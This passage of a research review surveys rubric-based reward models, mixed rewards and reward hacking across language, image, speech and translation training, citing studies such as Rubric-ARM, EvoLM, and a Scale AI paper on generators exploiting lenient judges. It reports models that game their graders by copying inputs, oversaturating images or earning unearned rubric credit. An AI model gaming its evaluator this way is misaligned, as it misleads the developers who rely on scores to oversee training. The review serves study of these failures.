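Most of the evaluator's skill seems to come from the stage before reinforcement learning, in which both models imitate synthetic rubrics and judgements. Qwen3-8B, the starting model for both roles, averaged 58.9 when prompted to write rubrics and judge with them. An earlier system that trained the two roles separately by imitation averaged 70.1, so alternating reinforcement learning added about 4.7 points.

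Xu and colleagues then train a generator with GRPO, using the finished rubric writer and judge to compute its rewards. The judge compares each response with a reference response twice under the same rubric, once in each order, and the reward is the share of the two comparisons that the response wins. This raised a 7-billion-parameter generator's average score on instruction-following and general requests from 46.8 to 55.4. Training with RM-R1 instead, a judge that reasons at length before choosing, raised it to 52.3. The writer and judge improve together during their own training, but they don't change while the generator trains, so correcting any weakness it exploits would require another round of training.

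### Scoring one response at a time

GRPO requires a score for every response in a group, so a judge that needs two responses is awkward to use with it. *Rubric-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with Rubric-ARM, trains a judge that scores each response separately. The judge still learns from preference pairs. It scores both responses in a pair several times. Each score of the preferred response gets a reward of 1 if it is above the rejected response's average score, and each score of the rejected response gets a reward of 1 if it is below the preferred response's average.

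Comparing with an average reduces the effect of noisy scoring. If the scores vary normally with standard deviation σ and the preferred response's mean score is higher by Δ, the probability that a score earns the reward is

J = Φ(Δ / (σ · √(1 + 1/n)))

where n is the number of scores per response and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When Δ equals σ, the probability is 76% with one score per response and 83% with eight. It can't exceed 84% however many scores go into the average, because the individual score being tested remains noisy.

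The rubric writer gets a reward of 1 when the frozen judge scores the preferred response higher, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics. Removing the penalty lowered the evaluator's average from 73.1 to 72.3.

Jiang and colleagues also change how the judge scores a criterion. They replace yes-or-no verdicts, which often give two responses the same total, with the probability that the judge assigns to "true" minus the probability it assigns to "false". If the judge assigns "true" a probability of 95% for one response and 60% for another, the scores are 0.90 and 0.20 instead of 1 and 1.

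The judge's probabilities give GRPO differences to learn from, but those differences may reflect how easy a response is to grade rather than how good it is. On InfoBench, the probabilities resolved 98 of 140 ties correctly, compared with 63 for random numbers. On IFBench, they resolved 68 of 115 correctly, compared with 67 for random numbers, so they carried almost no useful information about those ties. They still preserved far more of the already correct verdicts than random numbers did.

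Rubric-ARROW's evaluator averaged 69.3 after the imitation stage and 73.1 after reinforcement learning. Rubric-ARM's published average on the same benchmarks is higher, at 74.8, although the comparison table in *Rubric-ARROW* omits it. A judge that sees both responses has an easier task when the test is to choose between them. The two evaluators were almost equal as rewards for GRPO. Averaging the instruction-following and AlpacaEval results in the same way gives 65.4 for Rubric-ARROW, 65.7 for Rubric-ARM, and 63.6 for Rubric-ARROW without its reinforcement learning stage. The main ablations in these studies don't train one model while keeping the other frozen throughout, so they don't isolate the benefit of training both.

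Preference labels tie an evaluator to human judgement only if people supplied them. Both studies train on OpenRubrics, a public collection of preference pairs and rubrics. Rubric-ARM's imitation stage also uses UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback. Rubric-ARROW's judge first learned to imitate judgements from GPT-5-mini. If the labels are systematically biased, training rewards the evaluator for reproducing that bias.

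### Agreement with correct answers

For maths problems, the known answer can replace a preference label. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses answers to identify useful criteria. Its method, RLCER, comes partly from ByteDance's Seed laboratory. One model both solves problems and writes rubrics for the reasoning in its solutions. A criterion might require the solution to check edge cases. A separate 4-billion-parameter judge, frozen during training, checks which criteria each solution meets.

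RLCER keeps a criterion if the solutions differ on it and if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer. Suppose four of eight solutions are correct. If three correct solutions and one wrong one meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion counts as valid. If two of each meet it, the correlation is zero and RLCER discards it. The rewards are

for the solution: (1 if the answer is right, otherwise −1) + (rubric score from 0 to 1)

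for the rubric: (valid criteria) / (all criteria) + (1 if the format is correct, otherwise 0)

A wrong answer earns at most 0 and a right answer earns at least 1, so good marks for reasoning never make up for a wrong answer. Training updates the model in both roles at every step. It uses PPO instead of GRPO because GRPO compares a group of outputs to the same prompt, and each rubric responds to a different solution.

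The test for validity is fairly weak with eight solutions. Suppose four are correct and four meet a criterion unrelated to correctness. At least three of the correct ones will meet it by chance about 24% of the time, which is enough for the criterion to count as valid. The test also can't work when all the solutions are right or all are wrong, because correctness doesn't vary. Read literally, it would also reject a sensible penalty, since a flaw found mainly in wrong solutions correlates negatively with correctness.

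Sheng and colleagues compare RLCER with RLVR, which rewards only the answer.

| Benchmark | RLVR, 4B | RLCER, 4B | RLVR, 8B | RLCER, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.38 | 29.38 | 34.79 | 37.50 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.21 | 30.63 | 32.50 | 33.33 |
| AMC 2023 | 79.53 | 81.88 | 84.53 | 86.41 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.16 | 44.91 | 46.56 | 48.77 |
| SuperGPQA engineering | 39.75 | 40.19 | 42.94 | 45.00 |
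| SuperGPQA medicine | 28.50 | 31.63 | 38.31 | 36.50 |
| SuperGPQA science | 42.88 | 41.81 | 48.81 | 50.25 |

RLCER did better in 11 of the 14 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in two. Its average lead was 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger. Some differences are tiny. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so the larger model's gain of 0.83 points on it equals a quarter of a question. The consistency is more persuasive than any single result, but training again with a different random seed could easily change several of the results.

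To test whether training the rubric writer mattered, the researchers removed the reward for valid criteria and kept only the reward for correct formatting. On the three maths benchmarks, the full method learned more steadily and gradually pulled ahead of this ablated version, which still beat RLVR. So part of the benefit came from scoring the reasoning at all, even without training the writer to choose better criteria. The paper gives these results as curves from the larger model, without a table of final scores.

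The curves also show that, with the validity reward, the average correlation between meeting a criterion and answering correctly rose during training, while the solutions' rubric scores fell as the criteria became harder to meet. Without that reward, the correlation stayed flat and the rubric scores rose. This fits the argument that an untrained writer's criteria gradually stop being informative.

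In another experiment, solutions earned reward only from their rubric scores, not for correct answers. Accuracy still improved, whereas random rewards produced no gain. RLCER used the known answers to select the valid criteria, so it still needs problems with known answers. The experiment shows that information from those answers can reach the generator through a rubric.

Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an attempt to extend such signals to open-ended tasks. The model acts as a critic, comparing pairs of its own responses using three sets of rubrics: general values, rules intended to prevent reward hacking, and instructions that human annotators wrote for particular contexts. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic with results from tasks that a program can check, so that the critic would change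 along with the generator.

The hope is that training the critic to recognise correct code or mathematics also improves its judgement of writing and advice. That seems plausible for qualities such as logical consistency, but less so for tone or tact, which unit tests don't measure. The report warns that the rubrics may favour confident answers even where uncertainty is appropriate, partly because they discourage hedging. Updating the critic on checkable tasks wouldn't necessarily correct this, since those tasks have definite answers.

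### Separating the generator's own responses

Most open-ended prompts have neither a preference label nor a known answer. Li and colleagues create preference pairs from the generator's own history. Their method, EvoLM, assumes that training improves the generator, so it treats a current response as better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. The reward for a rubric is

R = 0.7 × (score of the newer response − score of the older one) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0)

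Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, is both the generator and the rubric writer. It trains for 50 steps in one role and then 50 in the other. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge applies the rubrics throughout.

The small judge strongly influences which kinds of rubric earn a reward. For a prompt about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the writer initially gave equal weight to five criteria, such as using a correct method to find the maximum. After training, it put 80% of the weight on giving the answer 144, so the judge could look for a number instead of following a proof. Across 100 prompts, the share of criteria containing a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

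This makes grading easier, but the rubric writer has to solve the problem correctly. If the writer's expected answer is wrong, the judge will reliably reward it. Since the writer and the generator share weights, they may also make the same mistake.

The study compares EvoLM with other rewards on twelve benchmarks. The averages below, for code and for the other ten benchmarks, are calculated from its scores on individual benchmarks.

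| Training reward | All twelve | Two code benchmarks | Other ten | AlpacaEval alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork preference reward model | 59.7 | 57.1 | 60.2 | 28.3 |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 61.9 | 67.7 | 45.5 |
| Rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 67.5 | 66.1 | 67.8 | 45.9 |
| RLCER | 66.7 | 74.2 | 65.2 | 37.2 |
| Rubric-ARM | 67.5 | 70.4 | 66.9 | 35.9 |
| Writer trained first, then generator | 68.3 | 74.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 |
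| EvoLM | 69.3 | 77.4 | 67.7 | 42.2 |

EvoLM has the highest overall average, but its lead over untrained Qwen3-8B rubrics comes entirely from code. The two are level on the other ten benchmarks, and the untrained rubrics scored 3.7 points higher on AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended responses. Developers can often use unit tests as a reward for code. The experiment therefore offers little support for co-evolution on the tasks where rubrics are most needed.

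The comparison with RLCER and Rubric-ARM is looser than the table suggests. RLCER trained only on maths problems, while EvoLM used a broad mix of prompts. For Rubric-ARM, Li and colleagues used the released writer and judge without further training. The row in which the writer trains first is a closer comparison, and it shows a 1.0-point advantage for training both together.

That advantage is small compared with the effects of other choices. The paper describes two other ways to make pairs. In one, the model guesses which question a response answers, then answers the guessed question, and this less relevant response becomes the worse one in the pair. In the other, a response written with the rubric in view counts as better than one written without it. The method section describes mixing all three kinds of pair as the default, but the ablation table marks the older-versus-newer pairs alone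 as the main setting. That setting scored 69.3. The mixture scored 67.8, only 0.3 points above untrained rubrics.

Li and colleagues also tried different frozen judges. If a weak judge limited the generator, a larger one should help.

| Size of frozen judge | Rubric accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Generator's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.1 | 67.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| 4 billion | 61.6 | 66.5 |
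| 8 billion | 59.5 | 67.1 |
| 14 billion | 67.6 | 69.0 |

Larger judges were generally much better at ranking prepared responses, but they did not consistently train better generators. This weakens the claim that the judge's ability is the main limit, at least for an 8-billion-parameter generator on these benchmarks. The generators' scores rise and fall without a pattern, so differences of one or two points may be mostly noise.

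A rubric writer trained with one judge may also learn that judge's quirks. To reduce this risk, the researchers trained other writers with five small judges and, in some versions, rewarded agreement among the judges. When a different 7-billion-parameter model applied the rubrics on JudgeBench, the single-judge writer scored 40.2, and three versions of the five-judge writer scored 46.2, 38.0 and 31.1.

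The best evidence that EvoLM's rubrics are valid comes from a comparison with expert rubrics. The researchers collected responses to health and research questions and had GPT-4.1 rank them using rubrics written by experts. EvoLM's rubrics reproduced the expert-based order for 58.4% of the health pairs and 59.3% of the research pairs, compared with 53.0% and 57.2% for rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B and 52.5% and 51.0% for those from GPT-4.1. EvoLM therefore did better than both models on material unlike its training data, though chance alone would give about 50%.

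EvoLM's central assumption is that newer responses are better, which is reasonable while training goes well. But if the generator starts to flatter users because the current rubric rewards it, newer responses will contain more flattery, and the rubric writer will get more reward for criteria that favour it. Unlike the age of a response, a preference label or a known answer could contradict such a criterion.

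### Keeping an outside rubric as an anchor

Ding and colleagues don't assume that newer responses are better. In EvoRubrics, the generator writes several answers to each prompt while the rubric writer produces several rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger frozen model, scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics, which limits the influence of any one of them. A rubric's reward has four parts with equal weight:

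R = 0.25 × (spread + diversity + similarity + improvement)

Spread is the standard deviation of the rubric's scores, and similarity is the judge's rating of how closely the rubric matches one prepared beforehand. Diversity measures how much the criteria differ in meaning. Improvement is the gain in score under the prepared rubric after the generator revises its answers using the new rubric.

A rubric that ranks the answers backwards can spread their scores as widely as one that ranks them correctly. Only the similarity and improvement terms favour the correct ranking, and both depend on the prepared rubric. EvoRubrics therefore uses co-evolution to adapt an existing standard, while EvoLM tries to work without one.

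The generator and the writer share a base model but have separate adapters, small sets of additional weights that training can change independently. Both adapters update at every step, so the writer responds to the generator's latest behaviour much sooner than in EvoLM. Ding and colleagues trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 harder ones and three other benchmarks. They also ran a self-supervised version without prepared rubrics. It drops the similarity term and measures improvement with the new rubric itself.

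| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| After imitation, before reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Prepared rubrics, fixed | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics, self-supervised | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |
| EvoRubrics, full | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |

The self-supervised version did well on HealthBench, the source of its training prompts, but on the other three benchmarks it scored below both the original model and the checkpoint where its reinforcement learning started. So a generator and a rubric writer can improve each other on one kind of task while the generator gets worse at others. The full version, anchored by the prepared rubrics, avoided most of this damage.

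The self-supervised reward is circular because it measures improvement with the new rubric. A rubric that asks for an easy addition, such as a safety warning, earns credit when the generator adds one, whether or not the answer gets better. Ding and colleagues found that the self-supervised writer judged safety questions particularly well, which they attribute to a drift towards the safety concerns in its medical training data.

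The evidence for the full version's gains is also limited. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the generator may have learned that judge's preferences, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. In an ablation, training with a frozen rubric writer produced a better generator than training with the fixed, prepared rubrics, but a worse one than the full method. Some of the improvement therefore came from replacing the prepared rubrics with model-written ones, which helped even when the rubric writer learned nothing from the generator.

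None of these rubric methods updates the generator, the rubric writer and the judge together. Each removes one possible limit on the generator and leaves another in place. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen judge in their own method limits how complex the criteria can become.

| Method | Source of supervision | What is trained | What stays frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | Human examples at first, then the model's own scores | One model that responds and grades | Grading instructions |
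| Meta-Rewarding | The model's own scores and its comparisons of its own judgements | One model that responds, grades and compares grades | Instructions for grading and comparing |
| Rubric-ARM | Preference labels | Rubric writer and judge in turn, then the generator | Writer and judge while the generator trains |
| Rubric-ARROW | Preference labels, after imitation of GPT-5-mini's judgements | Judge and rubric writer in turn, then the generator | Writer and judge while the generator trains |
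| RLCER | Known answers | One model that solves problems and writes rubrics | Judge |
| Kimi K2 | Preference data at first, then results from checkable tasks | Generator and critic | General rubrics |
| EvoLM | Order of the generator's older and newer responses | One model that responds and writes rubrics | Judge |
| EvoRubrics, full | Spread of scores and prepared rubrics | Generator and rubric writer | Judge and prepared rubrics |
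| EvoRubrics, self-supervised | Spread of scores and improvement under the new rubric | Generator and rubric writer | Judge |

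## Does a second signal stop reward hacking?

Mixed rewards are based on the idea that a preference score and an objective check correct for each other's errors. Peng and colleagues found support for this in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, but they optimised only mildly against the combined reward. Image generation is a harder test because researchers routinely train on both kinds of score, sometimes for thousands of steps, and many of the resulting faults are obvious at a glance.

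HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore are two common preference scores, both from models trained on people's choices between images. Among objective metrics, GenEval checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. Grounding DINO is an object detector that looks for the things a prompt names.

Whether a second score helps depends on how each score reacts to a given fault. Suppose the fault changes the first score by Δ1 and the second by Δ2. Under a weighted sum, the fault pays whenever

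w1 · Δ1 + w2 · Δ2 > 0

If a fault raises the first score, the second score discourages it only by falling enough to outweigh the gain. If the second score doesn't change, the fault adds as much reward as it did before.

### Janus-Pro under different rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on four rewards: HPS, Grounding DINO, the two together, and ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They trained for about 3,000 steps and tracked eight scores throughout. In each run, most of these scores were not part of the reward.

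Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score, but the scores for correct content fell. The HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the content scores and lowered those for preference and image quality. PickScore, which is also a model of human choices, didn't rise consistently under any of the rewards, including HPS. The HPS run was apparently learning to produce images that HPS scores highly rather than images that people in general prefer.

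The images were consistent with the scores. The HPS-trained generator produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, while the generators trained on the detector or ORM produced plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle.

Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains. The benefit is clearest for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the images. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

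| Training reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.4 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| HPS | 41.6 | 47.5 | 65.3 |
| Grounding DINO | 44.5 | 51.7 | 54.4 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 47.8 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 47.8 | 64.7 | 58.8 |

Each reward alone made the images less realistic, but the two together made them more realistic than before training. Using both also improved the match to the prompt by 4.4 points, compared with 1.1 for the detector alone. This is good evidence that preferences and metrics can correct each other's errors.

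Hong and colleagues still found oversaturated colours under the combined reward. Under all four rewards, they also found distorted structures, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with a clean and a distorted image for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is close to chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, or about 71%, because a bent racket is still recognisable as a racket. In those pairs, HPS alone would determine which image had the higher combined score. Adding some of the other candidate metrics would have made the problem worse. MANIQA, an image-quality metric, scored the distorted image higher in 122 pairs.

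The researchers added a third signal, ArtifactReward, to address this fault. Its score is the probability that a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They refined the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward reached 80% accuracy on the pairs, compared with 68% for the best existing reward.

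Adding this signal to HPS and the detector raised realism by 7.7 points and lowered aesthetics by 8.8, which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colour. Adding it to HPS alone raised realism from 47.5 to 66.1, far more than adding the detector did. A signal that reacts to the fault improved realism more than one that accurately measures a different quality. But the benchmark scores all come from models, so they don't show how many distortions a person would still notice.

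### Delay and prevention

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in steps. When GenEval was the only reward, the models soon learned to draw the right objects with little or nothing behind them. GenEval doesn't check the background, so leaving it empty doesn't lower the reward. HPS should be able to detect a missing background.

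Adding HPS produced richer scenes that still contained the requested objects, but it only delayed the shortcuts and made them milder. They could still dominate after long enough training, so Liang and colleagues advise stopping early. One likely reason is that Δ1 and Δ2 change during training, as the generator finds versions of a shortcut that lower HPS less. The evidence is example images rather than a count of faults, so the length of the delay is unknown.

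Part of the delay may come from slower training. After 300 iterations on GenEval alone, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached a GenEval score of 0.96 with GRPO. When the researchers added HPS and CLIP, a measure of how well an image matches its text, the score was 0.77. With their own method, which learns to predict each reward separately, the score fell less, from 0.98 to 0.92. Only a third of the prompts in the mixed runs came from the GenEval set, so the generator also trained less on that task.

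Comparing runs at the same reward can show whether a method corrects reward hacking or only slows training. Liang and colleagues did this for the KL penalty. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it showed similar faults at similar rewards. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for language models. The same comparison for HPS would show how much of its benefit comes from correcting reward hacking.

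Shekhar and Zhang (2025), however, report in *ROCM* that penalising divergence from the starting model prevented reward hacking in the consistency models they trained, which generate an image in a few steps. Both findings could be right if Shekhar and Zhang's penalised runs ended before the reward reached the level at which faults appear.

### When one signal is easier to raise

A second signal can also fail even when it reacts correctly to the fault. In *Trust Your Critic*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image editor on two scores from reward models they had built. Execution measures whether the editor made the requested change, and consistency measures whether it left everything else alone. Both scores are learned, so this doesn't test human preferences against a fixed metric, but the problem can arise in any weighted sum.

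When the consistency and execution scores were each weighted 0.5, the editor learned to return the source image almost unchanged, because this easily gave a high consistency score, while execution was hard to improve. *ProductConsistency* (2026) describes the same behaviour with product photographs, where a reward for visual similarity led the editor to reproduce its input.

Zhao and colleagues then raised the weight on execution to 0.6. They report in the main text that this only slightly reduced the copying, but in an appendix they report that execution partly recovered while the editor began to neglect consistency. On both benchmarks, the editor did worse than it had before training.

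| Training reward | GEdit-Bench: edit as requested | GEdit-Bench: image quality | GEdit-Bench: overall | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6 × execution + 0.4 × consistency | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| Execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

The equal sum produced the highest image quality and almost no editing, because an untouched photograph looks fine. A developer who monitored only image quality would have thought training was going well.

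The researchers settled on the form in the last row. Three hypothetical outputs show how it differs from a sum. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Output | Execution | Consistency | Equal sum | 0.6/0.4 sum | Final form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Clumsy edit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Good edit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

All three rewards give the good edit the highest score. But an editor that can't yet make good edits can only produce a clumsy attempt or a copy. The equal sum scores the copy higher, the reweighted sum scores the two equally, and the final form scores the attempt higher.

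In the equal sum, raising consistency by 0.1 adds 0.05 whatever the execution score, even for a copy. In the final form, it adds 0.04 times the execution score, which is nothing for a copy and 0.04 for a perfectly executed edit. Raising execution by 0.1 in the final form adds between 0.06 and 0.10, which is always more than the same increase in consistency adds.

The constant 0.6 lets an editor learn to make the right change first, and then to make it without disturbing the rest of the picture. If the reward were only execution times consistency, an editor that made the right change but disturbed the rest would get zero, whereas with the constant it gets 0.6.

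Zhao and colleagues used the same structure to fix a problem in text-to-image generation. When the generator was rewarded only for following the prompt, it answered short prompts with a black shadow in the shape of the requested object. They multiplied the prompt-following score by (0.4 + 0.6 × quality), so a shadow could no longer get the full score.

Changing the formula doesn't correct errors in the scores. *PreserveReward* (2026) warns that existing evaluators of image editing may miss subtle changes to a subject's markings, texture or identity. An edit that slightly alters a person's face could therefore get a perfect consistency score under any of these rewards.

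### A separate target for each prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, object to fixed weights for another reason. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others, so a target that is modest for one prompt may be out of reach for another. They argue that using a single target for all prompts pushes the generator into shortcuts on prompts where it can't improve the output any further. They write the usual loss as a constant target minus the weighted sum of rewards. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so in practice training keeps pushing the weighted sum up on every prompt, however high it already is.

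Their method sets separate targets for each prompt. Before training, the generator makes 50 images for each prompt, and several reward models score them. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The Pareto frontier for that prompt is the set of images that no other image dominates. If three images score (9, 3), (6, 6) and (5, 5) on two rewards, the second dominates the third, and the first two form the frontier.

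During training, the method compares new images with this frontier. It matches the scores of dominated images to points on the frontier using optimal transport, which here minimizes the total squared distance between matched points. The pull on an image therefore weakens as it approaches its target. The method doesn't need weights to trade one reward against another. The starting generator has already reached every target, so no target requires scores that only a shortcut could produce.

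The method also removes reward models that begin to cause collapse. GPT-4o periodically inspects the generator's images for early signs of it, and if it finds any, the system drops the responsible reward and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In a test on 200 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time. The system dropped two of the four rewards, CLIP and HPS, which had predicted human choices with 60.3% and 72.9% accuracy. It kept ICT and HP, which had reached 87.6% and 88.5%. Ba and colleagues had built ICT and one of the two test datasets in earlier work. Training then continued with frontiers drawn from the generator's latest images, so the targets could rise, and protection depended on the two remaining rewards.

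Ten people preferred the Pareto-guided images 79.6% of the time over those from a weighted sum of all four rewards, 76.3% over those from the untrained generator, and 61.3% over those from training on HP alone. These figures suggest that training on the weighted sum was no better than leaving the generator untrained, and worse than training only on the strongest reward, HP. Adding weak signals to a strong one can therefore make the images worse.

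The comparison doesn't show how much the frontiers contributed. None of the weighted-sum baselines used only the two strong rewards, so dropping CLIP and HPS may account for much of the gain. All four rewards are learned models, and the experiment includes no object detector or other fixed check.

### Speech and translation

In speech synthesis, human ratings and automatic metrics can move in opposite directions. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a Korean speech model on two automatic scores, a speech recogniser's error rate when transcribing the output and the probability it assigned to the text. The researchers then asked listeners which of two recordings sounded more natural and converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

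| Model | Transcription errors | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO on the two automatic scores | 2.20% | 754 |
| Same, plus similarity to the speaker's voice | 42.63% | 879 |
| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

Of all the systems tested, the model trained with GRPO produced the clearest speech by the automatic measure but received the lowest rating from listeners. On the usual Elo scale, the gap between its rating and the original model's means listeners would prefer the original about 91% of the time. The trained model spoke in a near monotone, which is easy to transcribe but unpleasant to hear.

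Shin and colleagues used a harmonic mean rather than a plain sum as their reward. A harmonic mean stays low if any component is low, so a strong score on one measure couldn't make up for a weak score on the other. This didn't help, because neither component measured pitch or phrasing. Adding a third score, for similarity to the speaker's voice, didn't solve the problem either. The model often failed to stop speaking, and the error rate rose to 42.63%.

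The researchers then dropped the automatic rewards and trained with DPO on 200 human comparisons per round, which restored the variation in pitch. DPO beat GRPO by a wide margin, but the second round's 40-point lead over the original model is uncertain because 27 listeners cast only 596 votes across nine systems. The third round scored below the original model.

Later speech systems combine the two kinds of signal. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) counts a reward for expressive style only if transcription errors stay below a threshold, which rules out expressive gibberish. *EmphTTS* (2026) adds a reward for emphasis to counter monotone speech. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) rescales its fidelity and realism scores within each group before adding them. It sets a minimum standard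 deviation so that the rescaling doesn't enlarge tiny differences.

In machine translation, two signals that measure different things can still miss the same errors. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) began with MetricX, a model that scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect) and agreed with human ratings better than any rival in a 2024 evaluation. Its scores barely depend on which language a translation is in. For an English sentence meant to be translated into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36, better than a Chinese one at −2.91. Generators trained on MetricX sometimes learned to repeat the source sentence, which could earn a perfect score.

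The researchers added a second signal that matches the words of the source with those of the translation and penalises omissions and additions. It catches faults that MetricX misses, such as an invented extra clause. But if the source is copied instead of translated, every word matches itself, so the copy also gets nearly full marks from the second signal. With the researchers' weight of 20, a copy would earn close to the maximum combined score.

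A third check, which identifies the language of the output, closed this gap. Any output in the wrong language gets −25, whatever its other scores. The researchers also had to mask passages that switched between languages, because the check alone didn't reliably detect them.

MetricX's strong agreement with human ratings did not reveal this weakness, because people seldom rate translations that are copies of the source. To learn whether two signals make different errors, a developer has to score outputs that contain the fault in question, as Hong and colleagues did with their distorted images. This test covers only faults that someone has already seen or imagined, and a generator may develop other faults during training.

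## How generators game a judge whose rubric is fixed

A developer who trains on a rubric mostly sees the judge's scores, which can rise even when the responses don't improve. This can happen through judge error, where the judge credits criteria that a response doesn't meet, or through rubric omission, where the judge applies the rubric correctly but responses get worse in a way that no criterion covers.

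*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, measures the two problems separately. The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter generator on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own fixed rubric. They trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses but was not used in training.

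### Credit that the panel rejects

The researchers first compared the judges' verdicts with the panel's majority vote on responses from the untrained generator. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were mostly lenient. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts were wrong passes and 4.4% were wrong failures.

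Those figures describe ordinary responses, whereas training favours responses that the judge overrates. To follow this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the generator answer 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. They looked only at criteria that the training judge credited at the current checkpoint but not at the previous one:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

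Suppose the judge newly credits a response to the chest-pain question for telling the user to call an ambulance (weight 5) and for naming the warning signs (weight 3). If all three panel members reject the credit for warning signs, the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

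By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the whole panel rejected nearly two thirds of the generator's new credit. The panel's own score for that run rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the training reward kept rising. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same climb of about 25 points, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

The exploitation rate is hard to interpret. A judge that scores a criterion inconsistently may credit it for the first time even though the response hasn't improved, so even an untrained generator would have a rate above zero. These accidental credits also make up a larger share of new credit as real improvement slows, which could explain some of the rise in the rate.

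But that can't explain why the generator also got worse on HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics and a different grader, GPT-4.1. With the weak judge, its score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper reports a quarter). With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still 31.6 at step 450.

The panel can be wrong. The researchers tested it against about 3,200 verdicts from human experts in each field, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and failures equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored in the same range, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. When the panel rejects credit that the strong judge gave, the mistake may therefore be the panel's. The researchers call their exploitation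 rates a lower bound because a criterion counts only if all three members reject it. But the rates are a lower bound only if unanimous rejections are nearly always right, and the unanimous verdict matched the experts no better than a single member's did.

### Three kinds of judge error

A language model diagnosed each of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria in the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three kinds.

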